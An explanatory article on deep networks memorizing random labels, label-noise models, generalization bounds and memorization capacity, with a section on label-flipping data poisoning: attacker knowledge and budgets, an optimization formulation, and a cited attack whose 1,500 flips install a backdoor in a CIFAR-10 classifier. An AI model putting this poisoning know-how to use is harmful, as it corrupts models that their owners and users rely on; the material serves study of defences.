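# Deep networks trained on random labels: memorization, noise tolerance and what they mean for label-flipping attacks

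## What are random labels, label noise and label flipping?

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. For example, a photograph of a dog may be labeled "cat", or a spam message "legitimate", and the training program treats the wrong label as correct. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, report that the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%. The causes they list include non-expert annotators, labels scraped from the text around an image, cases that are difficult even for experts, and deliberate tampering.

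Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, can reproduce training labels assigned entirely at random. They can also predict well after training on data in which random wrong labels far outnumber right ones. Both findings concern errors that occur by chance. In a label-flipping attack, a form of data poisoning (tampering with training data), an attacker changes some training labels but not the inputs, and chooses the changes for the harm they do. Whether tolerance of random errors also protects against errors chosen by an attacker depends on exactly how the labels are wrong.

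### Training a classifier on CIFAR-10

In supervised classification, a program learns to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes from examples that are each marked with a class, called the training label. CIFAR-10, a standard set of such examples, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The training set has 50,000 photographs, exactly 5,000 per class, and the test set has the other 10,000. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups.

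For each image the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to one. Training needs a number for how badly those probabilities miss the label, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. If the label is "dog" and the network gives "dog" 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.1, an even guess among ten classes, it is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Averaged over $n$ training images $x_i$ with given labels $\tilde y_i$, the quantity to minimize is

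$$L(\Theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\Theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Stochastic gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. It draws a small batch of images, computes the direction in which a change of weights would reduce the batch's loss fastest, moves the weights a little that way, and repeats with another batch. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, train a ResNet-32 (a 32-layer image network) on CIFAR-10 by going through the training set 200 times in batches of 256, which comes to about 39,000 steps.

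The formula uses the given label $\tilde y_i$, not the true one, so a wrong label affects the weights in the same way as a right one. Late in training, a wrong label affects them more, because a network that has learned what dogs look like has almost no loss on correctly labeled dogs but a large loss on a dog labeled "cat". Memorization means fitting a label like this one, which can't be predicted from the patterns the example shares with others.

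Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the network's top prediction matches the given label. Clean test accuracy is the share of unseen, correctly labeled images that the network classifies correctly. Dey and Islam's network reaches 92.57% clean test accuracy when trained on correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. When some training labels are wrong, high training accuracy is no longer a good sign. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a network that predicts the true class of every training image has a training accuracy of only 70%. A network with 100% training accuracy reproduces every given label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation.

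### Three shapes of label noise

The noise rate, ε, is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. It doesn't specify how the errors are distributed across classes and inputs. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) describes this distribution using $\eta_{ki}(x)$, the probability that an input $x$ of true class $k$ receives the label $i$. Each table below uses three equal-sized classes and ε = 0.30.

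Under uniform label noise, every example has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being mislabeled, and every wrong class is equally likely. With $c$ classes, an example receives each wrong label with probability $\varepsilon/(c-1)$.

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

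Under class-dependent label noise, the probability and direction of an error depend on the true class but not on the individual example. Annotators confuse cats with dogs and leave trucks alone:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Oyen and colleagues define the spread of the noise as the number of different wrong labels given to examples of a class. For cats, the spread is two in the uniform table and one here.

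Feature-dependent label noise lets the input itself matter, so one row per class no longer suffices. Suppose half the images in each class are blurred:

| Image | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, clear | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, blurred | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Dog, clear | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dog, blurred | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Truck, clear | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Truck, blurred | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

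The noise rate is the same in all the tables. In the first two, most cats of every kind are still labeled "cat", but in the last, a blurred cat is more likely to be labeled "dog" than "cat". A network that learns the given labels faithfully will therefore learn to call blurred cats dogs.

Human error looks most like the last table. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote of the three lowered ε to 9.03%, while picking a wrong label wherever any worker had given one raised it to 40.21%. Most errors were between classes that look alike. Trucks and automobiles were mislabeled as each other at a rate of roughly 25 to 30%, far above other pairs, and animals tended to be mislabeled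 as other animals. Wei and colleagues also found that the errors depended on the particular image as well as its true class.

Random labels are the case of uniform noise in which every row of the table is the same (one third, one third, one third), so the label carries no information about the input. Some random labels are correct by chance, so ε is two thirds with three classes and 0.9 with ten. Raising ε further makes the labels informative again. At ε = 1, a label of "cat" means the image is not a cat.

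### Two ways of counting noise

Papers on this subject report noise levels that look comparable and are not. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the source of the best-known random-label experiments, keep the dataset at a fixed size and replace labels in it. With probability $p$, each image's label gives way to one drawn uniformly from all the classes. The draw can land on the true class, which happens once in $c$ times, so

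$$\varepsilon = p\,\frac{c-1}{c}.$$

A CIFAR-10 dataset that is "50% corrupted" in this sense has wrong labels on 45% of its images. In other papers, including Oyen and colleagues', 50% means that half the labels are wrong.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, instead keep all the correctly labeled examples and add α randomly labeled ones for each. This α is the dilution ratio. A fraction $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the enlarged set has random labels, and the same allowance for lucky draws gives

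$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{c-1}{c}.$$

For α = 100 and ten classes, one of every 101 labels is correct by construction and about ten more are correct by chance, so about 89.1% are wrong. If all 101 labels were random, an average of 10.1 would be correct.

The two procedures can leave very different amounts of usable data at the same ε. The table shows calculations based on CIFAR-10's 50,000 correct labels, not experimental results. Rolnick and colleagues took CIFAR-10 up to α = 10 and used α = 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

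| Procedure | Wrong labels (ε) | Correct labels | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, $p$ = 0.5 | 45% | 27,500 | 50,000 |
| Add, α = 1 | 45% | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Replace, $p$ = 1 | 90% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Add, α = 10 | 81.8% | 100,000 | 550,000 |
| Add, α = 100 | 89.1% | 550,000 | 5,050,000 |

The rows for $p$ = 1 and α = 100 differ by less than one percentage point in ε. At $p$ = 1 the labels carry no information about the images, while at α = 100 all 50,000 original correct labels remain available, if training can pick them out. Rolnick and colleagues therefore separate the effect of losing correct examples from the effect of adding noisy ones, and report that losing correct examples hurts learning more.

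### An attacker who chooses the errors

Rolnick and colleagues explicitly model bad labels as a random process, not as the work of an adversary. An adversary's flips are a kind of feature-dependent noise, chosen to do damage. In the binary version of CIFAR-10, each image takes up 3,073 bytes, and a flip changes only the one that stores the label. Dey and Islam point out that outsiders can reach the labels through crowd workers who annotate the data, or through a teacher model whose outputs serve as labels for training another model.

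Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, took up the problem with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, stated it as an optimization. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $c_i$ be the cost of that flip, and let $f_z$ be the classifier that the victim ends up with after training on the altered labels. The attacker looks for

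$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y, f_z(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c_i z_i \le C,$$

where $V$ is the loss and $T$ a set of test examples. The difficulty hides in $f_z$: every candidate set of flips calls for training the victim's model afresh. Choosing 20 flips among 300 examples already allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and Xiao and colleagues gave up on an exhaustive search after a month of computing. Practical attacks approximate.

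Even approximately optimal label flips can do far more damage than random ones. On a toy problem with 100 training points in two dimensions, Xiao and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Each strategy they compared flipped 20 labels (ε = 20%). Random flips hardly changed the error rate. Among the deliberate strategies, flipping the points nearest the class boundary, as a careless labeler might, had the least effect. Their optimized flips raised one machine's error from 3.2% to 32.4%. This small experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be for a deep network on CIFAR-10.

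A description of such an attacker must state what it knows, how much it can change and what it wants. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) divide knowledge into knowledge of the training data, of the model and of the test inputs. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has almost none, and the many cases in between are gray-box. For instance, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's family of models but not the loss function, the training procedure or the weights. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can still train a substitute, work out which labels to flip against it, and hope that the same flips work on the victim's model.

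The flip budget is the number or fraction of training labels that the attacker can change. Dey and Islam allow 1,500 flips out of 50,000, so ε is 3% if the other labels are right. The rate can be much higher within one class. In one of their attacks, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips changed the labels of dog images, so 28% of all dog images had a wrong label.

An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, ruin one class, ruin a subgroup within or across classes (blurred cats, say), or get a single chosen input wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that label flipping may take a large percentage of bad examples to degrade a whole model, whereas a handful with the desired label can change the prediction on one target. The number needed to ruin a subgroup grows with the subgroup's size. Clean test accuracy mainly reveals the broad attack, since getting an entire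 CIFAR-10 class wrong lowers it by at most ten points, and getting one test image wrong lowers it by a hundredth of a point. An attacker may also want to install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a pattern that the attacker adds later. Dey and Islam's 1,500 flips install one and lower clean test accuracy by about three points.

### Fitting wrong labels and predicting well

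Training accuracy measures whether a network can fit wrong labels, while clean test accuracy measures whether it still predicts well after training on them. The literature on attacks often conflates the two. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, cite the finding that networks fit completely random labels, infer that deep models do not inherently tell correct labels from incorrect ones, and conclude that they are "highly susceptible to label flipping attacks". The inference is invalid, because in a fully random CIFAR-10 about a tenth of the labels are correct by chance and no learner could tell which. The experiment therefore cannot show whether networks tell correct labels from incorrect ones when there is a pattern to learn.

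Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, cite the same work for the claim that deep models are "inherently vulnerable to random label noise". This claim has better support, because Zhang and colleagues also replaced only some of the labels and found that test error rose steadily with $p$. That result is evidence about prediction, but only for random errors in a dataset of fixed size, where each replacement also tends to remove a correct label, and for networks trained until they fit every training label.

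In their dilution experiments, Rolnick and colleagues mostly reuse the same images, giving each its correct label once and random labels in all its other appearances. A network that returns one answer per image cannot match contradictory labels, whatever its capacity, so the results are about prediction and don't show whether a network can fit random labels.

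## Can a deep network fit labels that carry no information?

A deep network can fit labels that carry no information. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one and trained several image networks with the same settings they had used for correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached training accuracy at or near 100%, while clean test accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing.

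### The randomization test

Statisticians use randomization tests to check whether a result depends on a real association, by scrambling the data, rerunning the analysis and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues kept the images, the network and the training procedure the same, and removed only the relation between image and label by assigning labels at random. Each image keeps its random label throughout training, so the network is trained on the same pairing in every epoch (a full pass through the data) and has a chance to memorize it.

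They also scrambled the images, which shows whether memorization relies on the structure of natural photographs. The experiment had six conditions:

| Condition | Images | Labels | Pattern left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Unchanged | Correct | All of it |
| Partially corrupted labels | Unchanged | Random with probability $p$ | Less as $p$ rises |
| Random labels | Unchanged | All random | None |
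| Shuffled pixels | One rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image | Unchanged | All of it, but neighboring pixels are no longer neighbors |
| Random pixels | A different rearrangement for each image | Unchanged | At most the overall mix of colors |
| Gaussian | Random noise with the mean and variance of the real images | Unchanged | None |

In the main runs, Zhang and colleagues trained without the usual regularizers, which are meant to discourage memorization. These include weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (turning off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images). For both random and true labels, the step size started at 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the network, and shrank by 5% per epoch.

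The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without regularizers. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
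| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception predicts far better than the MLPs when trained on correct labels, yet all four networks fit random labels about equally well. So a network's ability to fit random labels doesn't show whether it is a good image classifier.

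The result nearly holds on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, fit 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With dropout and weight decay, it still fit 91.18% of the random labels.

Regularizers did little to prevent memorization on CIFAR-10. With weight decay, the small Inception and the larger MLP still reached 100% training accuracy on random labels. With augmentation, Inception reached over 99%, though only after Zhang and colleagues changed a decay setting and trained for longer. AlexNet was the exception, as it failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on. With the same weight decay, it reached 100% training accuracy and 77.36% test accuracy on true labels. Weight decay therefore prevented memorization while still allowing the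 network to learn, but this result covers only one network at one default strength.

Random labels increased total training time by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. It started falling sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class, which would make it easier to give them different labels.

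With partially corrupted labels, the network fit the whole training set at every $p$. Training took longer as $p$ rose, and test error climbed steadily toward 90%, the level of guessing. At intermediate values of $p$, a network that had reproduced every wrong label could still predict better than chance. (Whether it learns the pattern before it fits the errors is a separate matter, which these final accuracies can't settle.)

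Networks that memorize the same random labels can predict different labels for new images, which a test accuracy of 10% does not reveal. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same randomly labeled CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they disagreed more as training went on, even as each grew more confident. This counts against the networks all using the same similarity rule, such as giving a new image the label of the most similar training image, though each could have its own similarity rule.

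### A network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels

The experiments show that training finds weights that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such weights always exist for a very simple network. It has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target numbers, a network of this kind with $2n+d$ weights outputs exactly those targets. It computes

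$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max\big(\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\;0\big),$$

where $a$ holds $d$ numbers and $b$ and $w$ hold $n$ each.

The proof takes three steps. The first is to project every point $z_i$ onto a line, at position $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$, choosing the direction $a$ so that no two points share a position. The second is to place one threshold before each point, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. Unit $j$ then outputs zero for every point before its threshold, so the outputs of all units on all points form a triangular matrix, $A_{ij}=\max(x_i-b_j,0)$, with positive numbers on the diagonal. The third is to solve $Aw=y$ for the output weights, which is always possible for such a matrix.

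Take three points in the plane, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,4)$, with the labels 1, 0 and 1. Projecting onto the horizontal axis fails, because the first and third points both land on 1. The direction $a=(1,1)$ works and gives positions 1, 3 and 5. With thresholds 0, 2 and 4, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\3&1&0\\5&3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\w_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

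The top row gives $w_1=1$. The middle row is then $3+w_2=0$, so $w_2=-3$, and the bottom row is $5-9+w_3=1$, so $w_3=5$. The network has eight weights, which is $2\cdot3+2$. If someone changes the middle label from 0 to 1, $a$ and $b$ stay the same because the hidden layer doesn't depend on the labels, and solving again gives $w=(1,-2,2)$.

Nothing in the construction makes it predict well on new points. With the original labels, the network outputs 2 at position 2 and −2 at position 4, neither of which is close to a label. It also needs large weights where points close together have different labels. If the third point were at position 3.2, with its threshold at 3.1, $w_3$ would have to be 14 instead of 5.

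Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers each. The theorem shows that 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labels for all 50,000 images, if each class is coded as a single number. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many weights. But the theorem describes a different network, with 50,000 units in its hidden layer. It also doesn't show that gradient descent would find the weights, so the evidence for practical networks comes from the experiments.

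### Why standard generalization bounds become uninformative

Learning theory tries to guarantee that a classifier with few training errors will also make few errors on new data. A typical guarantee adds a penalty for how flexible the set of available classifiers is. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility directly. Assign each training input a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, find the classifier in the set $\mathcal H$ that matches these labels best, and average over many rounds of coin flips:

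$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

A set that contains a single classifier scores 0, because one fixed answer matches coin flips only half the time. A set that can match every labeling scores 1. For two classes, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

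$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the error on new data and $\hat R$ is the training error. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If the network made no training errors and the complexity were 0.05, the bound would guarantee an error below 7%. But the randomization test very nearly measures this complexity, and the result is close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error is at most 102%, which is uninformative because no classifier's error can exceed 100%.

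The VC dimension, an older measure, is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Guarantees based on it need many more training examples than that number. A network that fits whatever random labels it gets on all 50,000 training images appears to have a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on its error on new images.

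Uniform stability fails for a different reason. It measures the most a trained network can change when someone replaces one training example. Because this is a worst case, its value is the same for true and random labels. It therefore cannot explain why the small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the reachable part were simple in the classical sense, training error on random labels would have to be high, and it was almost zero. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because these networks don't meet their conditions, and it doesn't mean that deep networks predict badly. *From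 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes more narrowly that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak.

Noisy labels also limit how tight a generalization bound can be. If a fraction $q$ of labels is unpredictable, in new data as well as in the training set, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but an error of at least $q$ on new data labeled the same way. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no bound on the gap between these two errors can then fall below $q$, however much data there is. Accuracy on clean test labels can still be high, because disagreeing with a wrong label doesn't count as an error there.

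### Bounds that depend on the data

Some bounds depend on the trained classifier and its training data. Margin bounds, for example, use the distance between training examples and the decision boundary. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the random-label result doesn't rule out such bounds. Zhang and colleagues had considered related bounds based on the size of the weights, and found that those too didn't seem to explain what they observed.

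Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the broadest case against the claim that theory needs rethinking. He relies on bounds that charge for the complexity of the one network that training returns and ignore how many others the architecture could express. Before seeing the data, assign each possible network $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

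$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

If a compression scheme fixed in advance stores the network in $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly $C\ln 2$. For a network that makes no training errors on CIFAR-10 and compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound is about 26%.

A network that fits all 50,000 random labels can't be compressed this much. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels by running the network on them. Random labels from ten classes contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, so on average the network can't be compressed below that size. At 166,000 bits the bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing and is consistent with the true error of 90%. Correct labels don't impose this minimum, because a network can fit most of them through patterns that many images share.

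So this kind of bound can distinguish learning from memorization, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of the same family for MNIST that were useful with true labels but vacuous with noisy ones. He also reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained a 16.6% bound on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, which is loose for this dataset but far from vacuous.

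Researchers still dispute how much this explains. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to accounts that end with a preference for simple networks, because the length of a description depends on the encoding, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model as such to good prediction. Wilson's bound avoids part of the objection by fixing the encoding before training. The bound certifies a network that turns out to be compressible, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions.

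### Linear and kernel models can do it too

Zhang and colleagues point out in the same paper that fitting arbitrary labels is nothing special to deep networks. A linear model with at least as many weights as training examples can generally do it. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs, $Xw=y$ has infinitely many solutions whenever there are more weights than examples and the rows are linearly independent. Stochastic gradient descent picks one of them. Starting from zero, it only ever adds multiples of training inputs to $w$, so $w=X^{\top}\alpha$ for some $\alpha$. Substituting this gives

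$$XX^{\top}\alpha=y,$$

which has exactly one solution, and the corresponding $w$ is the smallest of all those that fit.

The equation uses only the dot products between inputs. Replacing these with another measure of similarity gives a kernel model, which can also fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 46% on CIFAR-10 using a Gaussian similarity measure on raw pixels without regularization. First passing the images through a convolutional network with random, untrained filters lowered the error to 17%. So even a linear system that fits every training label exactly can predict well if it has suitable features.

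The norm of the weights doesn't explain this either. On MNIST, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Wilson adds that a Gaussian process, another kernel method, reproduces the experiment with partially corrupted labels on CIFAR-10, fitting every altered label while its test error rises gradually. A model therefore doesn't need depth to fit wrong labels and still predict, which researchers call benign overfitting.

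### How much can a network memorize?

The randomization test shows that a network has enough capacity to fit one dataset, but not how much capacity is left over. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the limit by training networks from scratch on larger and larger samples until they could no longer fit every label. They checked that each run had reached a minimum, to rule out too little training as the reason for a failure. Most of these tests used a synthetic set of 20 million images in ten classes. Networks fit far fewer randomly labeled images than they had weights, and convolutional networks fit more images per weight than MLPs or transformers did, even with random labels.

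The same networks could fit many more correctly labeled images than randomly labeled ones. The larger this difference, the smaller the gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for MLPs. How well a network fits random labels therefore predicts little about this gap unless it is compared with how well the network fits true labels.

Counting images ignores the fact that a label from a thousand classes carries more information than a label from two. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, count bits instead. They train language models on sequences of random tokens, the units of text such models process. A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p_\Theta(x)$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p_\Theta(x)$ bits. Without any knowledge of the sequence, the best possible is $-\log_2 Q(x)$,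 where $Q$ is the distribution that generated it. Any saving must be information stored during training:

$$m(x)=\max\big(0,\;-\log_2 Q(x)+\log_2 p_\Theta(x)\big).$$

For example, 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contain 704 bits. If encoding them with the trained model takes only 100 bits, the model has memorized the other 604. The total memorized across the training set grows with the number of sequences, then levels off at the model's capacity, which is about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

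Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues report for training at full 32-bit precision. They also found that the result depends on how long the model is trained. The same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.62 after 64,000, and the figure was still rising slowly at 256,000, so these capacities are lower bounds. When they froze the model and trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), those weights stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits each. The amount stored by adapters of nearly equal size differed by half, depending on which layers they modified.

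The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to one family of models trained for a long time on one kind of data, and other tasks give different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to assign random labels to short inputs, a task closer to the CIFAR-10 experiment, and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the capacity for factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country, at 2 bits per parameter.

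Even at the lowest of these figures, the small Inception network has more than enough capacity to store CIFAR-10's random labels. The labels contain 166,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits for each of the network's 1.65 million weights. Convolutional networks may store less per weight than transformers, but capacity would be a problem only if they stored far less.

Spare capacity also makes memorization faster. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of epochs needed to fit random labels depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of capacity that the labels filled. It was roughly $12\,e^{11.1f}$, or about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and 3,100 at half. Song and Ye fitted this curve to results from small transformers and give theoretical reasons for its form, but they don't derive it from the mechanism of training. Still, it may explain why random labels seemed easy to fit in 2016.

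On CIFAR-10, Attri and Guth found that the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images followed $a+b/n$, with $a$ about 35 for random labels and 10 for true ones, and $b$ about 75,000 for both. That gives roughly 36 epochs against 12 for the full training set, in line with the small constant factor in the original experiment. With a sixteenth of the images, random labels take about 59 epochs. Attri and Guth find it striking that each image needs fewer presentations when there are more unrelated images to memorize, and they haven't identified the mechanism. The reason may simply be a fixed start-up phase in training, since the $b$ term amounts to about 75,000 image presentations whatever the size of the dataset.

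Networks keep information about individual images even when their labels are correct. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the true ImageNet labels and added one layer, trained to predict a random label for each training image from the network's last internal representation. The random labels didn't affect the rest of the network. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of them correctly, but it failed when added to an untrained network. Discouraging this kind of memorization raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it for a different network on CIFAR-100.

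A network that can memorize random labels for the whole dataset has ample capacity to memorize an attacker's flipped labels. Specifying which 1,500 labels Dey and Islam flipped, and to which wrong classes, takes at most about 14,500 bits, less than a tenth of what the small Inception network stored when it fit random labels. Flips that follow a pattern take fewer bits.

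## Does a network learn the true pattern before it memorizes the errors?

When the label errors are uniform, a network usually learns the true pattern first. Early in training, it predicts the true class even for many training images whose given label is wrong, and it reproduces the wrong labels only later. Researchers call the first phase early learning. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, observed this in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 40% of the labels at random, which makes about 36% of them wrong. The order is less clear for errors made by people and for labels scraped from the web.

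### Real data has easy and hard examples

Deep networks can fit random labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they fit real data the same way, by memorizing each example separately. If so, every example should be about equally hard to fit, because fitting one image wouldn't help with the next.

They trained an MLP for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of examples. For each of 1,000 examples, they counted how many of the 100 networks got it wrong. With real data, many examples came out right in almost every run and others came out wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the counts varied only as much as chance would produce if every image were equally likely to be misclassified. Real images with random labels fell in between. The networks apparently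 found some patterns even there, perhaps because a few similar images got the same label by chance.

A second measurement asked how much each training example matters for the rest of training. Arpit and colleagues computed how strongly the average loss after $t$ training steps depends on the pixels of an earlier example $x$:

$$g_x^t=\left\lVert \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert_1 .$$

When a tiny network was trained on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, only some of the examples had a large effect on the loss, whereas nearly all did when the data were random. This would be expected if many real examples repeat a pattern that others already supply, while every random example has to be stored separately.

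### The critical sample ratio

Both experiments compare real data with noise. To follow what happens within one training run, Arpit and colleagues needed a measure of how complicated the network's current rule is. They used the share of images that lie very close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. An image $x$ is a critical sample if some other image $\hat x$, differing from it by at most $r$ in every pixel, gets a different prediction. The critical sample ratio of a dataset $D$ is

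$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\,\Big|\big\{x\in D:\ \exists\,\hat x,\ \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty\le r,\ \arg\max_i f_i(\hat x)\neq\arg\max_i f_i(x)\big\}\Big|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the network's output for class $i$. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody could see.

A network that separates cats from dogs with one smooth boundary has few critical samples. If it also has to label one cat a dog, among many correctly labeled cats, it needs an extra boundary around that cat, and unseen images nearby may be close to that boundary. The ratio ignores whether the original prediction was correct, so it measures the complexity of the rule, not its accuracy.

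The search for $\hat x$ moves the image in small steps that combine the gradient direction with random noise. It can miss an $\hat x$ that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. Arpit and colleagues measured the ratio on held-out images, because training keeps pushing the training images away from the boundaries after the network classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10 the ratio rose gradually during training and then leveled off. It was much higher for networks trained on random labels or random images than for networks trained on real data.

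### Accuracy peaks before the network fits the training set

In their most direct test, Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones, which made roughly 18% to 72% of the labels wrong. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network fit the remaining labels. The critical sample ratio rose steeply over the same period. So the network first found a fairly simple rule that predicted well, then replaced it with a more complicated rule that predicted worse. Both the peak and the final accuracy were lower with more noise, so early learning reduces the damage from wrong labels but doesn't eliminate it.

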